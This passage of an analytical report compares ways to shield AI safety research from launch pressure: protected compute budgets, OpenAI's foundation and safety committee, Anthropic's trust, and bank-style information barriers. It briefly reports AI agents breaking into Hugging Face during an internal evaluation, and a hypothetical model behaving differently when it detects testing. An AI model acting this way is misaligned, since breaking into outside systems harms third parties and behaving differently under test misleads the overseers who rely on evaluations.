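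A protected budget normally comes from headquarters, so evidence on who inside a company pays for research is also relevant. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared companies with central laboratories, which answer to headquarters, to companies whose laboratories answer to a product division. They measured an invention's influence by how later patents cited it. Inventions from central laboratories had a larger and broader influence, and headquarters' control of the research budget added to the effect. The evidence that central laboratories also draw on a wider range of technologies was mixed.

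A follow-up, *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019), examined what happens when a company changes how it funds research. It covered 96 large companies from an annual industry survey, run from 1991 to 2000, that asked what share of the research budget came from headquarters and what share from business units. The researchers matched the answers with records of which inventors had patented together. When headquarters' share rose, inventors who had never worked together began to do so, and the company's patents gradually drew on, and influenced, a wider range of fields. The new collaborations explain about 13% to 18% of the link between budgets and inventions. Shifting funding towards the business units had little effect on collaboration or on the range of fields. Argyres and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. A company that has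 already decided to pursue broader projects may centralise its budget for that reason.

Investors seem to prefer decentralised research. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, a study of 1,290 companies, found that central research is more scientific and broader in scope, but that companies with decentralised research had faster sales growth and a higher market value. This is also a correlation, but a chief executive who wants to protect a central laboratory still has to explain to shareholders why the company should be organised more like the slower-growing group.

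None of these studies measures the effect of protecting research from headquarters itself. OpenAI's system of compute credits already counts as central funding by their definition, since top executives hand out the credits. The studies suggest that central funding broadens research compared with funding controlled by product managers with quarterly targets, but they provide little evidence about companies whose top executives are themselves worried about a rival's launch.

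### Google DeepMind, FAIR and Safe Superintelligence

Google funded two AI laboratories for years from its search advertising profits, much as AT&T funded Bell Labs from telephone bills. It built Google Brain in-house from 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. DeepMind's researchers worked on games and protein structure without having to sell anything, although the company tried and failed to win legal autonomy from Google. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Their first joint project was the family of large models that became Gemini. In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app, its competitor to ChatGPT, into the laboratory.

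Google was not short of money, since its parent company, Alphabet, made a record profit in 2024. At Bell Labs, competition changed the research only after it had reduced the income, while at Google the mere prospect of competition changed the research. A more innocent explanation is that by 2023 the laboratories' own research had become the most valuable product Google could sell, and it would have been wasteful to keep apart two teams that needed the same chips and were building similar models. The merger succeeded commercially: Google DeepMind built Gemini 3, the model that prompted OpenAI's code red. But the merged laboratory protects research from launch dates less well than DeepMind did in 2020, because it now has launches of its own.

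Meta's laboratory, FAIR, lasted about ten years in its original form. Meta, then called Facebook, founded it in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Advertising paid for the laboratory, and its researchers published most of their work. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved FAIR closer to the team that builds AI for Meta's products. In 2025 he put it inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly hired group that was building its next large models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. FAIR ended the year smaller and inside a larger organisation whose main job was to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders could not have forced these changes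 on him. Meta had the income to protect the laboratory, but he gave other work priority.

Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike, tried to avoid the problem by founding a company with only one planned product, a safe AI system far more capable than people. He started the company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They wrote in their founding statement that its business model would shield safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave the company about $3 billion over the next year and a half, and reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Gross left in the middle of 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

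In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that staying out of the market spares a company from joining a race and making difficult trade-offs. But he also said that the plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change, because superintelligence might take a long time and it could be good for people to see powerful AI at work before then. The company had nothing on sale at that point and no launch to postpone, so a safety team there would not have faced a product deadline.

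Its budget is small. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $3 billion would last two months. Sutskever argued in the same interview that the gap in research is narrower than it looks, because large developers spend much of their compute on serving customers and on product features. Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts weakens this argument, since it finds that paying customers use only a minority of the compute. A laboratory that sells nothing can study its own models for as long as its investors allow, but it is much less certain that it can study models as capable as the ones the public is using, whose dangers matter first.

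### What could replace a monopoly's income

No AI developer has captive customers or a regulator that guarantees its costs. In *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, an interview from the Fuqua School of Business, Ashish Arora says that large companies mostly acted rationally when they gave up long-range research, because discoveries leaked to competitors and universities had learned to do much of the science. If he is right, appeals to a developer's goodwill will not bring back protected research budgets. The research would need a source of money that the company could not take back.

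**An endowment** is the simplest to picture. Suppose a developer wanted to permanently give its safety team the 3% of compute it has in the launch case. Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in early 2026, and 3% of that is $540 million. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need $13.5 billion, which Anthropic could have paid from the $112 billion it held in June. The difficulty is growth, as it was with OpenAI's 20% promise. If the company's compute doubled every year and the fund did not grow, the team's share would fall from 3% to less than 0.4% in three years. The fund's managers could avoid this by holding the developer's own shares, which rise with its success, but that would bring back the conflict the endowment was meant to remove, because the team's budget would drop whenever a delayed launch hurt the share price.

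Research funding set as a fixed share of revenue or compute grows with the company. Revenue is the worse measure, as Lucent's researchers discovered, because it falls in the years when managers are most anxious to ship products. Compute is the resource that research teams compete for. *The Next Bell Labs*, a blog essay by distressedscientists, who has never worked at a frontier developer, proposes a standing rule that gives long-term research 15% of annual chip hours "from a designated budget". That qualification weakens the rule, because managers who cannot change the percentage can still shrink the budget. A sound rule would count all the developer's compute, including customers' use and the largest training runs, and require someone outside management to check the total.

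Who can change the rule matters as much as the percentage it sets. The Bell charge was hard to abolish because it was written into contracts between dozens of companies and regulators had approved it, whereas a board can change its own policy at a single meeting.

A levy on all developers would be closest to what Bell had. Every company would pay the same percentage, so none could gain on its rivals by refusing, and customers could not avoid the cost by switching. This works only if the levy covers all competitors, including foreign ones and those that give their models away. The government would also have to choose who receives the money. A developer's own safety team would be an odd choice, since the company could then cut its own spending by the same amount. The 1956 decree suggests requiring recipients to share their results. That requirement would need a limit for safety research, since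 METR's experience at Anthropic shows that some findings could also help rivals build stronger models faster.

Companies can also fund research jointly without being forced to. The regional telephone companies did so with Bellcore until they sold it. American cable operators founded a similar non-profit, CableLabs, in the late 1980s, and it was still operating in 2006, according to a National Research Council report. CableLabs writes shared specifications, provides testing facilities and certifies equipment, but does no fundamental research. A joint AI laboratory of this kind would be more useful for routine safety tests than for working out why a model behaves oddly when it detects that it is being tested.

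Safe Superintelligence relies on patient investors, who can wait years but bought their shares to sell them one day at a higher price. *The Next Bell Labs* concedes that the great industrial laboratories were funded by their companies' own revenue, whereas AI developers still depend on outside money. Arora also mentions private foundations such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which expect no return on their gifts, as models for funding research. However, he is discussing universities and new ventures, and few foundations could pay for frontier-scale compute. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that universities and small companies cannot fully replace corporate laboratories, which brought many disciplines together at the scale that large technical problems need.

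Of these, a fixed share of all compute, written into an agreement with an outside party, looks the most practical for a single developer. A levy would be stronger, but it would need a law and the cooperation of several countries.

### The launch case under a protected budget

Suppose the developer had guaranteed its safety team 6% of compute from 1 January instead of 3%. If the team's progress up to 8 February depended only on compute, it would have found the odd behaviour in half the time, around 20 January. Six more weeks of tests would have ended on 3 March, two days after the planned launch. The delay would have cost about $14 million instead of $150 million, and the team would not have had to ask anyone for chips.

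This gain may be the best argument for the design. Much of the conflict between safety and launch dates comes from tests that start late or run slowly, and a team with enough chips has fewer of these conflicts. The calculation is optimistic, though. If the researchers noticed the behaviour because one of them had a good idea on 7 February, more chips in January would not have helped, and the six weeks would still run to 22 March. A fixed share also works badly in emergencies, because a team with 6% that suddenly needs 12% has to queue with everyone else again.

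The executives can still launch on 1 March, because the budget gives the team no say over the date. The team's members also still own shares and know what a delay would cost.

Copying Bell Labs would not relieve the pressure to release models quickly, because AT&T did not design its arrangement for that purpose. Funding research from telephone bills protected it from demands for quick returns. The arrangement gave Bell's scientists no power over when Western Electric shipped a new switch, but they had little need for such power, because AT&T had no competitors and was in no hurry. Frontier developers have several rivals and a launch calendar, and a research budget would not change either.

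## Putting research or oversight in a separate legal entity

A protected budget can pay for a safety team's chips, but it doesn't give the team authority over a launch. Company law can give someone that authority because it determines whom directors must serve and who can replace them. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to use it to keep commercial owners from having final control over powerful AI. Google rejected DeepMind's proposal. A charity now controls OpenAI's company, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

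### What legal form changes

A legal entity can own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning most of its voting shares; Britain's ring-fenced banks, for example, are subsidiaries of larger groups. A non-profit parent controls a business but has a charitable purpose and no owners to collect its profits. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a public purpose written into its charter. In a purpose trust, trustees must use the property they hold for a stated aim instead of for named people.

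| Form | Whom those in charge must serve | Who appoints and dismisses them | Who can sue them over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary with one owner | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Non-profit parent | Its charitable purpose | Usually its own board | The state's attorney general, sometimes fellow directors |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people affected by the business and the public purpose, in balance | Holders of the shares that elect directors | Larger shareholders |
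| Purpose trust | The stated purpose | Whoever the trust document names | Whoever the document or the law names |

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The board decides how to weigh the different interests, according to *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article in The Conversation by a scholar of non-profit accountability. Shareholders can sue over that balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public harmed by a model has no such right. This form therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but seldom forces them to.

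Legal form also determines who owns the patents, contracts and models, but it does not provide money, chips or staff. A charity can control an AI company and still depend on a supplier for the chips that run its models, and on researchers who can resign.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The Economist reported in 2019 that, before the sale, the two companies had signed an agreement that would put any human-level AI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. A former employee later told the Wall Street Journal that this board never met.

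In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, and that Google had recently ended the talks. The founders believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. According to Parmy Olson, who broke the story, they considered making DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have kept funding the research in return for an exclusive licence to the results. The account relies mostly on unnamed sources, and neither company published the terms under discussion.

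DeepMind was already a separate legal entity throughout these talks, a British company with its own directors, offices and accounts. But Google owned all of it, so the directors answered to Google. Its separate status did not stop Google from merging it with Google Brain in 2023.

DeepMind also had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. If the founders had left, they would have had to find that money elsewhere, and Google owned the inventions they had made since 2014. Their best chance to win independence was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

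### OpenAI before 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and by 2017 they had concluded that they needed a profit-making arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to KUCB's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In 2019 they created one beneath the charity and capped what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion and could receive up to 100 times that amount, with any profit above the cap going to the charity. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and still had no voting seat on the board, according to The Conversation's article.

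This design seemed to deny investors formal authority over the organization, because no investor could elect or dismiss a director and the directors' duty was to the charity's mission. OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

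- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- On Saturday, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal was not about malfeasance or the company's safety practices.
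- On Sunday, Altman negotiated with the board at OpenAI's office. The talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research laboratory.
- By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Sutskever signed the letter too.
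- Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The directors had the legal power to refuse, and Toner reportedly told executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if they had refused, Microsoft would have employed the researchers and kept its right to use OpenAI's technology, while the charity would have controlled a company without researchers.

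OpenAI's board had formal authority but did not control the company's compute and funding, its employees' incentives, or the information the board itself received. Microsoft supplied the compute, and Semafor reported that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of the $10 billion it promised in 2023. Altman's firing endangered a planned sale of employees' shares, which gave them a reason to want him back. The board also depended on executives for information. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so they could not have delayed it in November 2022.

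The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can delay a launch. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had dismissed the chief executive because of a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers. A board that held back a dangerous model might get more sympathy from staff than one that dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why.

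### The attorneys general's conditions

In 2024 OpenAI's management proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer oversee. Investors had a strong reason to want a change, because the $6.6 billion they supplied late that year would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a form that let them own ordinary shares without a profit cap.

American states supervise charities, so the plan needed two elected attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, to at least tolerate it. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings reviewed the plan for a year with her own lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed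 to leave the charity in control. The recapitalisation, which reorganised OpenAI's ownership, was completed on 28 October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received 27%, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*.

The terms are the most detailed rules that any public authority has set for control over a frontier developer. Most are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with Bonta (California Department of Justice, 2025).

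- The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the word "sole" applies only to appointments. The Foundation's board may decide to give these shares up.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
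- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release.
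- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive. Within a year, at least one more director had to sit on the Foundation's board alone.
- The company must provide staff, models, research and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
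- The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of the Class N shares.

The rule on what directors may consider is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which asks directors to balance a mission against profit. The rule forbids that balancing, but it applies only once a director has classified a question as one of safety. If the board treats a request for more testing compute as a budget matter, it may weigh shareholders' interests as usual.

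The committee's power over releases is also clearer than its power over research. Halting a release is the most severe measure named in the memorandum, which does not mention halting a training run or an internal test. The general approval right may extend that far, since it covers development. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release the committee could have stopped.

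### The first year under the new terms

The committee has disclosed little about how it uses this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had met certain conditions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, but does not require it to publish the committee's decisions.

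Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year after the agreement. They include two bank executives whom OpenAI added in July 2026. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. When the Foundation supervises the company, these nine are supervising themselves, and their annual training on their separate duties comes from the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

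The late exception was Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who led such work at OpenAI until 2021. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced him as the second director to sit only on its own board. He also has a seat on the safety committee and can observe the company's board without voting. The campaigners call this the bare minimum because it came only weeks before the deadline. That is fair about the timing, but one director with the technical knowledge to question a test result may matter more on this committee than several without it.

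Evidence from ordinary business suggests that overlapping boards can be a weakness. Danish charitable foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies did better financially when their foundation kept more distance, for instance by sharing fewer directors with them. This is a correlation, and it concerns profits, which are easier to measure than care over safety.

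In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The campaigners also say that OpenAI has disbanded four safety teams in about two years. If so, the committee either agreed, lacked the power to object, or had that power and did not use it. Outsiders cannot tell which because the committee's work is confidential.

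The California terms tie OpenAI to the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings describes that mission as including the safe development of the technology. The Conversation reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, but this common complaint is weaker than it sounds because a tax form does not amend the certificate.

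Both attorneys general have since opened investigations. At the end of September 2026, Bonta demanded documents about cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Delaware followed, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information and that it had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta's announcement does not mention the 2025 agreement or allege a breach of it.

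The only court case to test OpenAI's earlier structure ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Elon Musk, who gave the charity $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had done so by moving the charity's staff and inventions into the business. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the charity and the profit-making company dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions to his gifts, so there was no trust to enforce. In May 2026 a jury found that he had missed the three-year limit for suing, and the judge agreed, KUCB reports. Musk said he would appeal.

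Before the trial, OpenAI told both attorneys general that the suit could undermine their agreements, NDTV Profit reported. The verdict left the agreements in place. It also showed how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charity's purpose when the charity changes in steps over several years. Musk sued after OpenAI had taken its largest investment from Microsoft, and by then the time limit on his complaint had run out.

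OpenAI's postponed stock-market listing could put more strain on the arrangement. The memorandum does not mention a listing, and selling shares to the public is not among the events that require notice if the Class N shares keep their rights. The new shareholders could not appoint directors, but their trading would set the daily price of the Foundation's main asset. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which makes the Foundation's quarter of the company worth about $213 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation more than $2 billion that it could have spent on charity. A non-profit that depends on its shares in a developer for money is therefore also under revenue pressure, even though nobody owns it.

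### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law that shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A special class of shares, Class T, gives the trust the power to elect and remove most of the company's directors. Anthropic phased in this power as the company grew.

There are five trustees. The first group, which Anthropic announced in 2023, came from global health charities, the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), the defence research institute RAND and AI safety. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among them, left in 2024 for a government post before joining the OpenAI Foundation. Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's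 Supreme Court. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, a software executive, Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis. These are experienced business leaders, and none is known as an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from Anthropic's listing documents that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Unlike the OpenAI committee, the trustees cannot halt a release. They can only choose directors, who choose the chief executive, who decides about launches with the company's safety staff. Replacing directors would take too long to affect a launch three weeks away.

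Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who tracks AI developers' commitments, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority, so outsiders could not tell whether the investors could remove the trust whenever they liked.

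The listing gave the founders a larger role in controlling the company. Their 50.1% of the votes comes from a single Class F share, owned by a company whose members are the seven co-founders, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares. If fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. That would leave only the trust and ordinary shareholders, and Mowshowitz expects that the trust would then run the company.

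For now, Anthropic's protection against its investors depends mostly on its founders, who also own a great deal of stock. The trust would matter most if the founders left or disagreed with each other. It has not publicly overruled a chief executive, so it has not been tested the way OpenAI's board was when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

### What a court or an attorney general can add

The best argument for a separate legal entity is that a company cannot quietly drop it. OpenAI's promise of 20% of compute to the Superalignment team was a company policy, so managers could let it lapse without asking anyone. But its promise that a charity would control the business was part of the charity's legal structure, so when management tried to end that control, two attorneys general had to review the plan, and OpenAI changed it. Bonta's office then told Fortune (2025) that it would not go to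 court to oppose the revised plan, which implies it might have opposed the original.

An enforceable duty can also help careful directors, who may fear a shareholder lawsuit if they vote to hold back a profitable model. Under OpenAI's terms, the company's charter forbids directors to consider the shareholders' loss, so a director can cite that rule to explain why they disregarded it.

Attorneys general can investigate and sue, but they have few AI specialists and learn most of what they know from the company. A 21-day notice period gives them time to object to a change of control, but it doesn't help them learn that a safety test was never run. They also answer to voters, who want jobs. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises on safety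 and charitable assets. The memorandum requires the same 21 days' notice for moving the headquarters out of state as for a change of control. An official who wants to keep the company in the state may hesitate to take a step that could drive it away.

Anthropic's trust lacks even this outside supervisor. According to the company's 2023 description, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders with enough stock can enforce the trust, and they are the parties most likely to be unhappy with a delay.

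### Does the funder control the entity anyway?

Sceptics answer that legal form hardly matters, because whoever pays for an entity controls it. A frontier developer must keep raising money and buying chips, so investors and suppliers can get their way by threatening to withhold them. DeepMind could not leave Google because it depended on Google's money, and OpenAI's board could not hold out when Microsoft had the computers and was willing to hire the staff. In 2024 investors made their new funding repayable unless OpenAI changed its structure, and a year later OpenAI lifted the profit cap.

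This objection goes too far, because money did not decide everything in OpenAI's case. Management and investors had planned for the charity to lose control in 2025, but it kept the right to appoint every director and gained written rules on safety. The investors got what they cared about most, ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and could tolerate a committee that had not yet cost them anything. Funders therefore seem to be selective about what they fight for. A legal structure can survive where they don't fight it, but its survival is least certain when a halt threatens a large part of their investment.

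A developer's need for funders can also change. In 2023 OpenAI depended on a single supplier that could hire its whole staff. When Anthropic filed for its listing, it still had most of the $141 billion it had raised, and it buys compute from several companies, so no single supplier could force its board to back down in five days. Its employees still could, because a developer needs researchers however much money it has.

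### The launch case under a non-profit parent

Suppose the safety team in the launch case works for a non-profit parent with terms like OpenAI's. The team's 8 February finding and its request for six weeks and double the compute go to the parent's safety committee, and no executive with a sales target can soften the report before it gets there.

The committee can halt the release. Its members are not allowed to consider the $150 million in lost revenue or the shareholders' disappointment, so they should grant the delay if the finding worries them. The power to halt also helps the team get compute. The company might argue that the resources it must provide don't include the team's extra chips, and a court would need months to settle that. But the committee can block the release until the tests are done, which would cost the company $50 million for each week it withholds the chips. The company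 would probably provide them by 9 February.

This is a better result than a protected budget could give, but it depends on what the committee's members believe. The rule excludes money as a reason but still allows arguments about the mission that happen to favour selling. OpenAI's Charter, which the attorneys general require the company to follow, states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. If a rival planned to launch on 10 March, a director could vote to launch on 1 March, arguing in good faith that falling behind would let a less careful company lead.

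Researchers employed outside the company would have some protection, because it could not dismiss them as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. It could still close their accounts, and they would need its chips, training records and engineers' help every day. The parent would have to insist on access each time, and how hard it insisted would depend on its directors, most of whom, at OpenAI, also sit on the company's board.

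A three-week delay would probably not start a fight over control, but an open-ended halt to the company's main model might. Executives could threaten to leave, staff could sign a letter, and a supplier could offer them all jobs. The parent would then have to back down or risk losing much of the staff, the choice OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The need to pay researchers competitively makes this harder to prevent. A non-profit has no shares to offer, so to keep researchers whom rivals would pay millions, it must either raise a lot of cash or let them hold shares in the company whose model they are testing.

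## Information barriers and separate pay

The safety committee in the launch case can act only on the information it receives. If researchers tone down a finding because they know what a delay would cost, or because a product manager persuades them to, the committee will base its decision on a distorted account. Banks have a similar problem whenever one department could profit from influencing another or from knowing its confidential information. They use information barriers to control what passes between departments.

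### How banks build a barrier

A bank may be advising a company on a secret takeover on one floor while it trades the company's shares on another. Traders who heard about the takeover could buy the shares cheaply from people who had not. American law has required brokers to keep written procedures against this since 1988. Most barriers have four parts:

- **Restricted access.** The two departments work on separate floors and cannot open each other's files.
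- **Supervised contact.** A lawyer or compliance officer (an employee who checks that the firm follows the rules) sits in when the two sides talk. Bankers call this chaperoning.
- **Watch lists.** The compliance department keeps a secret list of companies about which the bank holds confidential information, and checks trades in their shares for signs of a leak. The list is secret because a new name on it would itself be a hint.
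- **Separate reporting lines.** Nobody on one side manages, evaluates or promotes anybody on the other.

A barrier of this kind can keep knowledge out or keep pressure out, and it can succeed at one while failing at the other.

The best test of whether information barriers work comes from Germany, where the same banks lend to companies and trade their shares. In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber matched regulators' records of individual trades with the national register of large loans to see how banks traded in the two weeks before companies announced important news. Banks tended to buy a borrower's shares before good news and sell before bad news, then reverse the position soon after the announcement. They did so even before unscheduled announcements, when they could not have been preparing for a known date. Expertise in the borrower's industry did not explain the pattern,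 which was stronger where the bank was more likely to have private information.

Some inside information seems to have reached these banks' traders, even though the banks were legally required to keep it from them. The researchers had data on trades and loans but not on conversations, so they could not show how the information reached them.

### Stock analysts and the 2003 settlement

Stock analysts at investment banks publish reports that recommend buying, holding or selling a company's shares. The same banks earn large fees from selling new shares for companies and advising on mergers, and companies prefer to hire a bank whose analyst praises their shares. In December 1999 Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's internet analyst, set a price target of $300 for CMGI, an internet investment company that regularly paid banking fees. Its shares were trading at $120 to $160. In an internal e-mail he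 wrote, "This is going all the way to 5." By June 2002 the shares traded below a dollar, according to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002).

In April 2003 ten investment banks, including Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement with American regulators. They agreed to pay roughly $1.4 billion, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). This included $875 million in penalties and surrendered profits and $432.5 million for research by independent firms. Regulators alleged that all ten had let bankers exert improper influence over analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. The banks neither admitted nor denied this. Two more banks joined the settlement in 2004.

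The settlement also imposed working rules, which the State of Maine's *Addendum A* gives in full for one of the banks, Bear Stearns. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator under SEC supervision, announced a broader rule for all American brokers, Rule 2241, in *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015). Both sets of rules cover all four channels.

| Channel | 2003 settlement | Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Senior managers set it without bankers' input and without regard to banking revenue. | Senior managers outside banking set it. |
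| Pay and career | Bankers have no say. Pay may not depend on banking revenue, and a significant part must depend on measured quality and accuracy. | No pay for specific deals or contributions to banking. A committee without bankers reviews it yearly. |
| Information | Departments are physically separate. Contact about business goes through research managers or takes place in front of legal or compliance staff, with listed exceptions. | Firms design their own barriers. Bankers may not see draft reports. |
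| Authority | Bankers have no say in which companies analysts cover. | Bankers may comment, but research managers decide. |

Some of the smaller terms would suit an AI developer. Analysts could advise the committee that approved a deal, and the bank had to give them a chance to speak to it without bankers present. A bank that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report giving the reason, which made it harder to drop a company quietly when an analyst's view of it became negative. Each bank also had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms for five years. An outside consultant chose the research, and the bank paid for it.

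In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's rules, partly because Rule 2241 had replaced them (the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025)), and a court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again without chaperones. Cook, in *Time to Move On*, replied that the chaperoning rule had covered only a few firms and had not stopped misconduct there. Cook runs FINRA, so he was defending his own organisation's rule, but he had a good example. In 2014 FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million because their analysts had helped them compete for a role in the planned stock-market listing of Toys "R" Us. Several of those firms were under the settlement at the time.

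### Did the analysts change?

Analysts became less optimistic around the time of the reforms. *Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that in mid-2000 about 74% of ratings were "buy" and 2% were "sell". By mid-2003 the figures were 42% and 17%. But the percentage of buy ratings began to fall in 2000, before any of the new rules, when internet shares were collapsing and optimistic ratings were harder to defend.

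A better test compares analysts whose bank worked for the company they rated (affiliated analysts) with analysts whose bank did not. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) makes this comparison before and after the reforms. Afterwards, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to recommend buying. They were still reluctant to give bad ratings, and Wang and Kadan's conference version of the paper concluded that the rules had only partially achieved their goal. An affiliated analyst who would once have written "buy" could now write "hold". Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations overall had become less informative to investors, partly because many banks had moved from five grades to three.

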